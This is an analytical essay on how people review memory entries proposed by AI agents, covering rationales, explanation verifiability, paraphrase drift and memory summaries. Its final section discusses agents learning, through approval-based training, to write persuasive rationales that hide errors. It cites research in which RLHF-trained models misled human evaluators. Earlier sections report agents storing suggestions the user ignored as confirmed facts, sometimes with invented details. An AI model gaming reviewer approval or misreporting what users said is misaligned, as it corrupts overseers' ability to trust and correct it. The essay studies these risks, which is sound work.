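As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how many correct and wrong entries people approve when they see the same proposed memories with and without the agent's rationale. The argument that rationales inflate approval therefore depends on how closely approving a memory resembles the tasks above.

The most serious objection comes from the MIT Solve study itself. In the early version of the paper, rationales had no detectable effect when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal. An agent that proposes a memory always recommends accepting it, so if written reasons sway people mainly towards rejection, a rationale on a memory prompt might be close to harmless.

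Okoone reports that the researchers link this asymmetry to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Another plausible reason is that a rejection keeps things as they are and spares the evaluator from backing a failure. By that logic, people should be harder to persuade when an agent proposes adding something to its memory than when it suggests leaving the memory alone.

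The instructions given to GPT-4 may also have contributed. The researchers asked it to name the criteria that a failing proposal did not meet, so its case for rejection could cite specific faults, while its case for passing had no comparable list. An agent's rationale for storing a memory can name specific benefits, which makes it a stronger argument than "nothing is wrong with this proposal".

The other experiments don't settle the matter, because their main results combine both kinds of advice, such as "reasonable" and "overpriced", and neither closely resembles a request for permission. A developer in the middle of a late release may also not see a one-line preference as a commitment. Then approval would be the easy choice, as rejection was for the MIT Solve evaluators, and the rationale would give the developer an excuse to approve.

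The MIT Solve study also found that rationales mattered for subjective criteria but not for objective ones, which suggests that their effect could depend on the kind of memory entry. An entry about an API version is close to objective, because a reviewer can open the file and check. An entry about a user's preference requires more interpretation. The user who wrote the original message is well placed to interpret it, but a colleague approving the entry on the user's behalf, or the user three weeks later, has much less to check the agent's account against.

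Memory rationales also tend to differ from the explanations in the advice experiments, which addressed whether the advice was right, for example why a car was too expensive. An agent asking to store a memory often argues instead that the entry will be useful. A hurried reviewer might then answer the easier question of whether faster deployments would be nice, and approve a preference the user doesn't have. This is a guess, because none of the four main experiments gave people a reason that was true but irrelevant.

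When an agent writes a rationale for every entry, the presence of a rationale also doesn't help reviewers tell correct entries from wrong ones. Reviewers could learn to ignore rationales, and the effect might fade after a few weeks. The advice experiments were too short to test this, since participants in the three online studies made between 15 and 20 decisions, while a developer may face memory prompts for months. But developers seldom find out that an entry they approved was wrong, so they have little reason to become more sceptical.

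Reviewers using a real approval screen may be easier to sway for other reasons too. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, doubling the time people spent on their own first answer lowered their odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 18%. Memory prompts usually don't ask for a first answer. In the used-car experiment, people had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, probably longer than most users spend on a single line of memory.

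A direct test could show reviewers the same entries in four versions: with no rationale, with an empty one, with a claim that the entry is useful, and with an argument that it is true. If the mere presence of a rationale sways reviewers, the empty one would raise approval of wrong entries about as much as the others. If reviewers confuse useful with true, the usefulness claim would cause the most wrong approvals on entries like the staging preference, which would save time if they were correct. If the MIT Solve asymmetry holds, reviewers would approve wrong entries at about the same rate in all four versions.

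## When an explanation helps a reviewer catch errors

Most explanations in the advice experiments gave people little to check. Someone who reads why a student will probably drop out can judge the reasons but can't look up the answer. Defenders of explanations can reply that the problem is with explanations of that kind, and that an explanation that makes an answer easy to check should help people reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones.

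### Explanations a reader can verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI predicts only that a route to the exit exists, the reader has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws the route, the reader can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which may be much quicker than finding a route. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions a computer can check quickly even though nobody knows a fast general method for finding them.

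An explanation can help a reviewer catch errors if the reviewer can check it, even if the AI made it up after reaching its answer. A faithful account of the AI's internal workings may be no help at all.

The same style of explanation can help a reader check one answer but not another. Suppose an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the praise, the reader still has to read the rest of the review for complaints. Like the highlighted praise, the agent's line about faster deployments may be accurate and still leave out what matters.

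Checking an explanation may also let a reviewer confirm a claim but not refute it. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may have another one. Likewise, a reviewer who finds that an agent cited the wrong line of code knows that the citation doesn't support the entry, but the entry could still be true.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five tasks where they thought it did, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. This support is less strong than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, when it is easy to judge an explanation verifiable because it helped.

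### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, avoided much of this problem by deliberately varying how much effort checking took and predicting the results. In their account, people decide whether to rely on AI by weighing effort against benefit, so they check an explanation when that is much less work than doing the task and when a correct answer is worth the effort.

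Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Highlighting its route made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, but not in the small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, since following them took about as much work as solving the maze. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In a separate experiment, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

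The researchers had expected highlighting to help in the medium mazes too, so we can't use their account to predict how hard a task must be for highlighting to help. The explanations also made errors unusually easy to see, because every wrong route went through a wall. An agent that misreads a message can write a rationale with no visible flaw. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few explanation techniques that are substantially easier to check than the task is to do.

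Memory review is a difficult case for this account because the reviewer spends the effort now and benefits in some later session, if at all. Suppose one proposed memory in five is wrong and every check finds the error if there is one. The reviewer then spends 50 seconds for each wrong entry caught if a check takes ten seconds, but 50 minutes if it takes ten minutes of reading a log. When checking takes that long, many people will trust the agent instead.

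### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The maze experiments used a simulated AI and an artificial task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used real models and two kinds of reasoning problem, and paid university students for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced another model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

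Explanations also produced no significant gain over the AI's answer alone in a second experiment, in which 100 students saw everything at once. In the first experiment, students had already answered twice before they saw an explanation, which might have reduced its effect.

The results were very different for questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Eighty students answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six and wrong on four. The researchers divided the students into four groups of 20.

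| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and an AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is the best evidence in favour of rationales. Recovery from wrong answers rose by 20 points, whereas it would have fallen if the AI explanations had only made people more willing to agree. The group with AI explanations also did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. The experiment had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether the explanations group also did better than people would on their own.

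However, Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery only when a participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and then chose the right one from the remaining options. A memory reviewer who rejects a wrong entry has done the job, even without knowing the correct wording. Because participants who switched to another wrong answer did not count as recovering, the recovery rates give only an upper limit on how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers: 52.5% with AI explanations and 72.5% with the answer alone.

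For the same reason, we can't calculate an exact d′ for either group. With AI explanations, d′ was at least 1.17. The answer-only group could have matched that only by accepting fewer than about 20% of the wrong answers. Given their recovery rate, they would then have chosen among the other three options about as well as by guessing. People that good at spotting wrong answers would probably have chosen better, so the AI explanations very likely improved discrimination.

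The size of the improvement is uncertain. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong AI answers, so the 20-point gain has a margin of error of about 15 points even if the decisions were independent. The paper also prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The accuracy result is more reliable, because the AI-explanation group was significantly more accurate than each of the other three groups.

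Explanations helped with one task and not the other. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a written explanation suits a written argument, while readers of an explanation about shapes have to translate the words back into a picture. They also point out that the models and the quality of the explanations differed between the tasks. Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, so the researchers gave it the numbers for some puzzles.

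The prompts may matter even more for memory. The researchers asked Claude for the best choice in each puzzle and the logic behind it, but they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every LSAT answer option, including how it related to the argument. Readers of the LSAT explanations could compare the options and check each comment against the question. A typical memory rationale is closer to the puzzle explanations, since it gives reasons for one entry and leaves out other possible wordings.

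The expert explanations in the LSAT experiment came from Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study, and Fok and Weld had classified them as not allowing verification. The expert explanations raised recovery less than the AI explanations did. This result fits Fok and Weld's argument if the comments on every option made the AI's answers easier to verify, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

### Explanations that expose a mistake

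An explanation can also help when its flaws are easy to see. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half.

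People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. They agreed about 73% of the time when there was no explanation, so self-contradictory explanations were only slightly better than none. The contradictions appeared in the explanations for just three questions, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

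Readers can find more mistakes if they can compare the explanation with evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, and let them open the evidence on the same screen. Explanations had no significant effect on whether people accepted wrong verdicts. Some participants wrote that a mismatch between explanation and evidence had alerted them to an error, but people given explanations were less likely to open all the evidence. These results also appear in Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

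Better wording alone probably won't make a mistake easier to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI judges could tell right answers from wrong ones when they read the justifications. Rephrasing the justifications or adding statements of confidence didn't reliably help. New information did help, either from comparing several attempts at the same maths problem or from an outside fact-check. Telling an agent to "write clearer reasons" may therefore make its text smoother without giving reviewers anything more to check.

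Zhu and colleagues also asked 19 students to judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference too small to mean much with so few students. Given a justification, AI judges that didn't reason before answering improved from 55.0% to 84.8%. A justification may be most useful to a reader who can't otherwise judge the answer, and a reviewer's ability to judge memories unaided varies greatly from one entry to the next.

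### Four kinds of memory

The table applies these findings to four common kinds of entry. The examples are invented, and the times are rough guesses.

| Kind of entry | What the reviewer can check | Likely cost | What the reviewer already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about code, with a line reference: "The test server uses port 8081" | The cited line | Seconds | Often a lot, if they work on the project |
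| Stated preference: "User wants summaries in bullet points" | The message in which the user said so | Seconds, if the message is at hand | Almost everything, if the reviewer is the user |
| Inferred preference: "User likes short emails" | The requests or edits behind the inference, and the user's own wishes | Seconds to minutes | Usually whether it is true, if the reviewer is the user |
| Lesson about what works: "Clearing the cache fixes upload failures" | The log of the run, or a repeat of the test | Minutes to hours | Very little, if the agent worked alone |

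An entry that records a fact about code, such as a port number, and cites the line is close to the Einstein example. The reviewer can open the file and read the number, so a rationale hardly matters unless it saves them a search. Reading the cited line is a weaker check if the entry states a rule, as GitHub's entry about API versions did.

An exploratory result in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that persuasive rationales also do the least harm when reviewers are checking simple facts. The study's 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. AI explanations made people accept more wrong answers overall, but had no clear effect on accuracy for short facts such as where a study took place. For lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article. The explanation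 group couldn't open the article, so a reviewer who has both might do better.

When a memory records a preference the user stated, the user is the best judge of whether it is accurate and doesn't need an argument for it. A quotation is enough, mainly to remind them whether they meant "this time" or "from now on". A colleague who reviews the entry needs the quotation more than the user does.

Inferred preferences are harder to check. The user can compare the entry with their own wishes, which no log contains, but a user who has never thought about how long their emails should be may accept the agent's description because it sounds reasonable. A good rationale would list what the agent saw, such as that the user shortened two drafts on the same afternoon. The user might then remember that both emails were to a colleague who was reading on a phone.

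The staging entry belongs here, although "User prefers" makes it look like a stated preference. If the agent's rationale were "You asked to skip the staging tests today because the release was late", the developer could see at once that a single late release doesn't show a lasting preference, and would have good reason to reject the entry.

The user has much less firsthand knowledge for checking a lesson from a long agent run. For example, an upload might fail twice, then work on the third attempt after the agent clears the cache. The user would have to find those events among hundreds of steps. A rationale that cites the three attempts makes them quick to find, but they confirm only the order of events. The network may have recovered by itself. To find out whether clearing the cache fixed the upload, someone would have to reproduce the failure and try again with and without that step.

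According to the cost-benefit account, a checkable rationale can help most with lessons, much as highlighted routes helped only in the hardest mazes. Lessons also give a reviewer the most reason to give up and trust the agent. If the agent can supply a short test that reproduces both the failure and the fix, the test can help the reviewer in nearly the same way as a highlighted route. Many lessons will have no such test, and then the reviewer can't verify the claim even if the rationale is honest and detailed.

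### Which rationales should help

None of the experiments above involved agent memory, so the predictions here are inferences from them. A rationale should help a reviewer tell correct entries from wrong ones if it points to something they can check faster than they could find it alone, such as a line of code, a dated message or a step in a log. It should also help if it shows how the agent got from the evidence to the entry, so the reviewer can notice a missing step.

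A rationale probably won't help a reviewer catch errors if it only says that the entry will be useful, states a general truth about software, or confidently restates the entry. Any of these could be written for a wrong entry as easily as for a correct one.

A checkable rationale isn't always enough to decide whether to approve a memory. A quotation can show that the email assistant's user is looking for another job, but not whether the user wants the assistant to remember it. Proof that the memory is accurate could even distract the user from considering whether they want it stored.

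A reviewer also has to read the cited source for it to work as a check. An agent can cite a real line that has nothing to do with the memory, and a reviewer who doesn't read it may find the memory more convincing just because it has a citation. Rationales that cite a source should therefore help most when the source is short enough to read at a glance.

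## What the agent's summary changes before review

A reviewer can ignore an agent's rationale but not its paraphrase, because the paraphrase is the entry, and later sessions use its wording once the reviewer approves it. On some screens, the paraphrase is also the reviewer's only account of the original event. If the agent leaves "today" out of the staging entry, the reviewer has to remember that detail, and an agent reading the entry next month can't recover it.

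Review may also be the last time anyone questions the wording. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of agent errors, describes agents that assume their memories are accurate and act on them without checking. GitHub's check of cited code doesn't cover preferences such as the staging entry.

### How an entry drifts from its source

An agent can write a clear, plausible entry and still change the meaning. The table shows five ways this can happen, using invented variations on the staging example.

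| What changes | What happened in the session | Entry the agent proposes |
|---|---|---|
| One occasion becomes a standing rule | The developer writes "skip the staging tests today" | "Skip staging tests before releases" |
| A request becomes a preference | The developer writes "skip the staging tests, we're late" | "User prefers to skip staging tests" |
| A guess loses its hedge | The developer writes "maybe the new cache is breaking the staging tests" | "The new cache breaks the staging tests" |
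| The agent's suggestion becomes the user's decision | The agent offers to skip staging tests for small releases, and the developer asks about something else | "User wants staging tests skipped for small releases" |
| An exception disappears | The developer writes "skip them for text changes, unless the payment page is affected" | "Skip staging tests for text changes" |

One entry can contain several of these changes. For example, "User prefers to skip staging tests" records a one-time request as both a rule and a preference. These are separate mistakes, because a developer who skips the tests every week might still hate doing it.

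Most of the entries in the table are wrong because something is missing, such as a "maybe" or an "unless". Reviewers can't see the missing word on the screen, so it is harder to question than a false one.

Language models seem prone to this kind of omission. *Gavel* (2026) tested 12 models on summarising long legal cases and found that their main failure was underspecification, or leaving out needed detail. For ten of the models, precision (the share of what they included that was right) was at least ten points higher than recall (the share of what belonged in the summary that they included). Someone who checked such a summary claim by claim would miss much of what was wrong with it. Agents may lose less when they paraphrase a single chat message, because it is far shorter than a legal case and the models did worse on longer cases. But a memory entry usually has to fit into one sentence,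 which may lead agents to leave out more.

The details that models omit are often the ones that limit a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. All of these models are now old, but the newer ones in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so current models may still have the problem.

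There is also some indirect evidence that language models remove hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after researchers took up language models, while assertive language stayed about the same. The pattern is consistent with models removing words like "maybe" without adding words like "certainly", but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that researchers changed their own habits over those years.

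People also simplify when they take notes, and they may be no better at it than models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes earlier studies in which readers preferred language models' summaries to human ones and the models' summaries contained fewer hallucinations. The paper disputes the hallucination count because it includes background that human writers add on purpose along with details that models make up. Even if models write better summaries on average, a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell which ones are bad.

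### Suggestions that the user never accepted

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied what happens to an agent's suggestion when the user doesn't respond to it. They wanted to know whether an agent's memory preserves the result of what linguists call "grounding", the process by which two speakers establish that they both understand and accept something.

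They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions. In four of them, the user accepts the proposal, accepts it only for invitations from friends in a painting class, accepts it and later changes it, or ignores it and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. The researchers spread the resulting 800 test cases over invented histories of 18 sessions for ten users.

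The researchers then gave the histories to two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which wrote memories in their usual way. Of the ignored proposals the agents kept, 86% to 100% appeared in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user.

| Agent and model | Accepted proposals kept | Ignored proposals kept | Share of kept ignored proposals stored as fact | Share of all ignored proposals stored as fact |
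|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes with Qwen | 89% | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| Hermes with DeepSeek | 62% | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis with Qwen | 41% | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| OpenJarvis with DeepSeek | 28% | 29% | 100% | 29% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The result is less severe than the headline figure because the agents never stored many of the ignored proposals. But even the best combination stored about one in five ignored proposals as a fact about the user.

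OpenJarvis kept accepted and ignored proposals about equally often, and stored almost all of the ignored ones as facts. A reviewer therefore couldn't tell from an entry's existence whether the user had agreed, and could probably tell very little from its wording. With no other information, the reviewer's d′ for such entries would be close to zero, however carefully they read.

Some of this follows from how the researchers set up the agents. OpenJarvis extracts facts about the user and has no field for whether the user accepted a proposal, so nearly everything it stores will look like a fact. The researchers also turned on its memory service, which is off by default. They had Hermes review its memory after every session, which gave it many chances to store something. A language model judged the stored records and no human approved them, so the figures indicate what a reviewer might face but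 not what they would approve.

The agents also lost users' limits and revisions. When a user had accepted a proposal within limits and the agent stored it, Hermes kept the limits in 59% to 73% of cases and OpenJarvis in 4% to 11%. When the user changed their mind, OpenJarvis almost never kept the outdated arrangement, while Hermes did so in 27% to 47% of cases. A reviewer who has learned to spot one agent's errors may need to look for different errors in another.

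A false memory can include invented details that a reviewer could easily take for evidence. In one case, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport would expire. LangMem, a memory system for agents, still stored "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions" and added that the user had chosen the author's reading of a particular memoir, which never happened. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models in the test followed the invented preference without checking.

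Chen and colleagues also measured how often an automated auditor could tell from the stored text whether the user had accepted or ignored a proposal. The auditor succeeded on 14% of the matched pairs with LangMem and 24% with Mem0, which also extracts short facts. It succeeded on 94% with A-Mem, which had stored the original exchange in the case the researchers describe. A person reading only a LangMem entry would probably struggle too, which is a strong argument for showing the source passage beside it.

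Agents don't have to make this mistake as often as Hermes and OpenJarvis did. In a smaller test with 40 scenarios, LangMem turned 77% of the ignored proposals it kept into general user preferences, compared with 10% for Mem0 and 2% for MemOS. This measure is narrower than "confirmed information or user facts", so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that a memory system's design greatly affects how often the mistake occurs.

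Real conversations are also less clear-cut than the scenarios. In a sample of 395 proposals from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, users explicitly accepted 7%, ignored 24%, and went along with 41% without saying that they agreed. A developer who goes along with skipping the tests once has accepted it for that release, and perhaps nothing more. If the agent later proposes to remember this as a rule, even the full conversation may not show whether the entry is correct. The developer may not remember the suggestion either, having paid it no attention at the time.

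### How faithful ordinary memories are

Evidence from real ChatGPT memories is more reassuring. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from people who had donated their chat histories. It reports that 84% of the entries overlap directly with the user's text and concludes that ChatGPT mostly represents conversations faithfully.

The 84% is the average share of words in an entry that also appear in the user's history, which in this comparison included the user's past messages and earlier memories. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

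Word overlap can't detect most kinds of drift. Three of the six words in "User prefers to skip staging tests" appear in the developer's message, so the entry scores 50%, slightly better than the average ChatGPT entry. Against the full chat history, this wrong entry could easily score 100%, because "to" is bound to appear somewhere in a long history, and "user" and "prefers" are common in earlier memories.

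A second measure, GPT-4o's rating of how well each entry followed from the user's history, is closer to what a reviewer needs to know. GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as things the user had said, directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings and agreed with the model about 94% of the time.

One of the weakly supported entries came from a user who wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", which ChatGPT stored as "User likes Nirvana." This is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. The agent in the staging example also infers a preference from a request, with more at stake.

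If GPT-4o was right, about 185 of the 2,050 entries had weak support or none, an average of nearly three for each of the 65 people who had any memories. Some of these entries may have been supported by files that users had uploaded, which the model couldn't see. The model may have missed other poorly supported entries, because the history included earlier memories, so one wrong entry could have supported another. The scale also had no category for passing events that ChatGPT recorded as permanent.

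The average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5 when GPT-4o saw only the triggering message. Many entries evidently draw on earlier messages from the user, so a review screen that shows only the latest message may make some correct entries look unsupported.

The findings of the ChatGPT study and the grounding study can be reconciled because the two examined different cases. Dash and colleagues looked at what ChatGPT stored, which was mostly things users had said about themselves. The grounding study deliberately created situations in which the right entry depended on whether the user had agreed, and to what. An agent could be faithful in most ordinary cases and still fail badly in those situations. This is a problem for reviewers, because a long run of good entries gives them little reason to look closely at the next one.

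### What benchmarks find

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for finding where memory errors arise. It uses long conversations with about 15,000 memory points, each with a known correct version, to test separately how well a system extracts memories, updates them and answers questions from them. Existing systems tended to make errors while extracting and updating, and these errors accumulated and carried over into later answers.

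In one example, a user says that a recent fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike. The system stores "Dislikes parrots", which reverses the user's meaning even though both words come almost straight from their message. In another example, the assistant wrongly recalls that a friend named Mark supported the user. The user replies by thanking their friends Linda and Joseph, but the system still stores Mark. The user would probably catch either mistake when reviewing the memory, but a colleague might not.

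Such losses can lead an agent to act wrongly when a user changes an arrangement. In the grounding study, agents that could read the whole conversation acted correctly 74% of the time, compared with only 40% to 59% for agents that used one of four memory systems instead. Some of that gap comes from failing to find the right entry later, which a review before storage can't prevent.

### A change in tone

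A paraphrase can also make the same facts sound better or worse. "User values fast releases" and "User releases software without full testing" could both describe the developer's late evening. Many people would approve the first and object to the second.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and used another model to classify each text as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's category differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases, and most of these changes were to or from neutral. For product reviews, the models most often made a positive text neutral, and complete reversals were rare. About 6% of summaries also drew noticeably more on the beginning of the source than on the middle.

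The four models, among them GPT-3.5 and the small Phi-3-mini, are far weaker than those in current agents. A single line of memory also has less room for tone than a summary of an interview. These figures describe only the texts, not how readers responded to them. Alessa and colleagues assume an effect on readers because earlier psychological research found that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The assumption is reasonable for memory review, especially if the reviewer reads the agent's wording before the source, but we can't use it to estimate how many more wrong entries reviewers would approve because of a flattering paraphrase.

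### Reviewing a summary of the memories

Some products also show the user a generated summary of what the system remembers. ChatGPT already does this by default, and Google began rolling out a summary for Gemini in November 2026. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that the feature groups personal details into categories such as work, relationships and preferences instead of listing disconnected facts, and that it includes a history of changes. Google officially offers it to adult subscribers in the US, but Keverenge could open it on the web with a free account outside the US.

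Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, explains that Gemini generates the summary when the user opens the page, drawing on connected apps as well as chats. The user can edit the text directly or type an instruction. Ellis had mentioned owning two cats in a conversation in Afrikaans, and this appeared in the summary in English, the only language the feature supports. A user in that position has to check the translation as well as the summary.

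After Ellis asked Gemini to remove the cats, it could no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, although it retained the information that Ellis had changed something about cats. The correction worked in this one trial, but according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), users should delete a past chat to stop Gemini from using it for personalisation. A developer who corrects the staging preference in the summary but keeps the old chat may therefore leave the source of the mistake in place, and it isn't clear whether Gemini could draw the same conclusion from it again.

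People are more likely to read one page like this than a list of 200 entries, and grouping related details can make a contradiction easier to see. For example, a summary of the user's work habits might put an instruction to always run staging tests next to an instruction to skip them.

The summary might also blend several memories into one statement. Suppose it reads, "You work on web services and like quick releases with light testing." The developer might accept this as a fair description without realising that it rests partly on an entry about skipping staging tests. Correcting the sentence is also less precise than correcting an entry, because the user can't be sure which memories the change will affect.

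An agent can drop a user's limit on a rule when it writes the memory entry, and again when it summarizes that entry. Hermes with Qwen kept the user's limits in 73% of the entries that needed them. If a summary of those entries did equally well, only about 53% of the limits would reach the reader (0.73 × 0.73). When a limit is missing from the summary, the reader might object to a rule that memory states correctly, or approve one that is too broad.

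As with ChatGPT's summary, a user may open the page only after the system has used a wrong entry. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that such controls leave users to find out for themselves what a system has remembered and to correct it piece by piece. They also cite research in which people rated a chatbot more highly when they could see its memory. A clear, friendly summary might therefore increase users' trust whether or not it helps them find mistakes.

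To test how a summary affects review, researchers could plant wrong entries in an agent's memory and compare how many users correct when they see the entries themselves with how many they correct when they see only a summary. They would need to count the wrong entries that the summary leaves out separately, because even a user who corrected every mistake in the summary would miss those.

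## Why agents may learn to write persuasive rationales

Reviewers' decisions can also affect what an agent writes later. A product's logs already record every approval and rejection, so a developer who wants better memories can use them as feedback without collecting new data. The developer can train the model on these decisions, rewarding it for entries that reviewers approve. The developer can also test several prompts for writing rationales and keep the one that gets the most approvals, or have the agent draft several rationales for each entry and show the one that another model predicts the reviewer will accept.

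Suppose the agent drafts two rationales for the staging entry. One is "You asked to skip the staging tests today because the release was late", and the other is "This will speed up future deployments". The first exposes the mistake, so the developer would probably reject the entry. A system that picks the draft most likely to be approved will therefore show the second, even though nobody designed it to hide anything.

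### What the approval rate rewards

The share of proposed memories that a reviewer approves depends on how many are wrong and on how the reviewer treats each kind:

approval rate = (1 − e) × correct-approval rate + e × wrong-approval rate

Here e is the share of proposed entries that are wrong. In the 100-entry example, e is 20%, and the reviewer who saw no rationale approved 85% of correct entries and 40% of wrong ones, which gives an overall approval rate of 76%. The agent can raise this to 80.5% by making half as many errors. It can also reach 80.5% without making fewer errors, if its rationales lead the reviewer to approve 62.5% of wrong entries.

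| | Wrong entries proposed | Wrong-approval rate | Approval rate | Wrong share of stored entries | Reviewer's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 40% | 76% | 10.5% | 80% |
| Half as many errors | 10% | 40% | 80.5% | 5.0% | 82.5% |
| More persuasive rationales | 20% | 62.5% | 80.5% | 15.5% | 75.5% |

A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell the last two rows apart, but the share of wrong entries in memory is about three times as high in one as in the other.

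A persuasive rationale can raise an agent's approval rate more than eliminating its errors would. This reviewer rejects 15% of correct entries, so an agent that never made a mistake would reach only 85% approval. The rationale in the earlier example raised approval to almost 86% without preventing any errors.

Approval rewards accuracy more strongly when the reviewer is better at telling correct entries from wrong ones. If the agent cuts its share of wrong entries by one percentage point, this reviewer's approval rate rises by 0.45 points, because the reviewer approves correct entries 45 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the source passage on screen, the approval rates were 88% for correct entries and 20% for wrong ones, so the same cut would raise approval by 0.68 points. A reviewer who can't tell the two apart gives the agent no reward for accuracy. Edits are more informative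 than plain approvals because they show what was wrong, but only for mistakes the reviewer noticed.

### Training on human feedback

Developers already train language models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings.

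*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. The models answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about the stories, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

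The evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less often, which left readers with fewer contradictions to help them catch a wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

These results are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that roughly 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story. When they repeated one of the three experiments with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't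 repeat the part with human evaluators. They still consider the danger plausible but think the original figures greatly overstate it, so those figures are a poor guide to ordinary training.

But the flaw they found resembles memory approval more than ordinary training. A reviewer who isn't shown the source passage, much like a reward model that never saw the story, can only reward text that sounds right. Wen and colleagues similarly defended this part of their design as a realistic picture of human evaluation. Unlike their model, which often had to guess, an agent usually has access to the whole session and could get the entry right.

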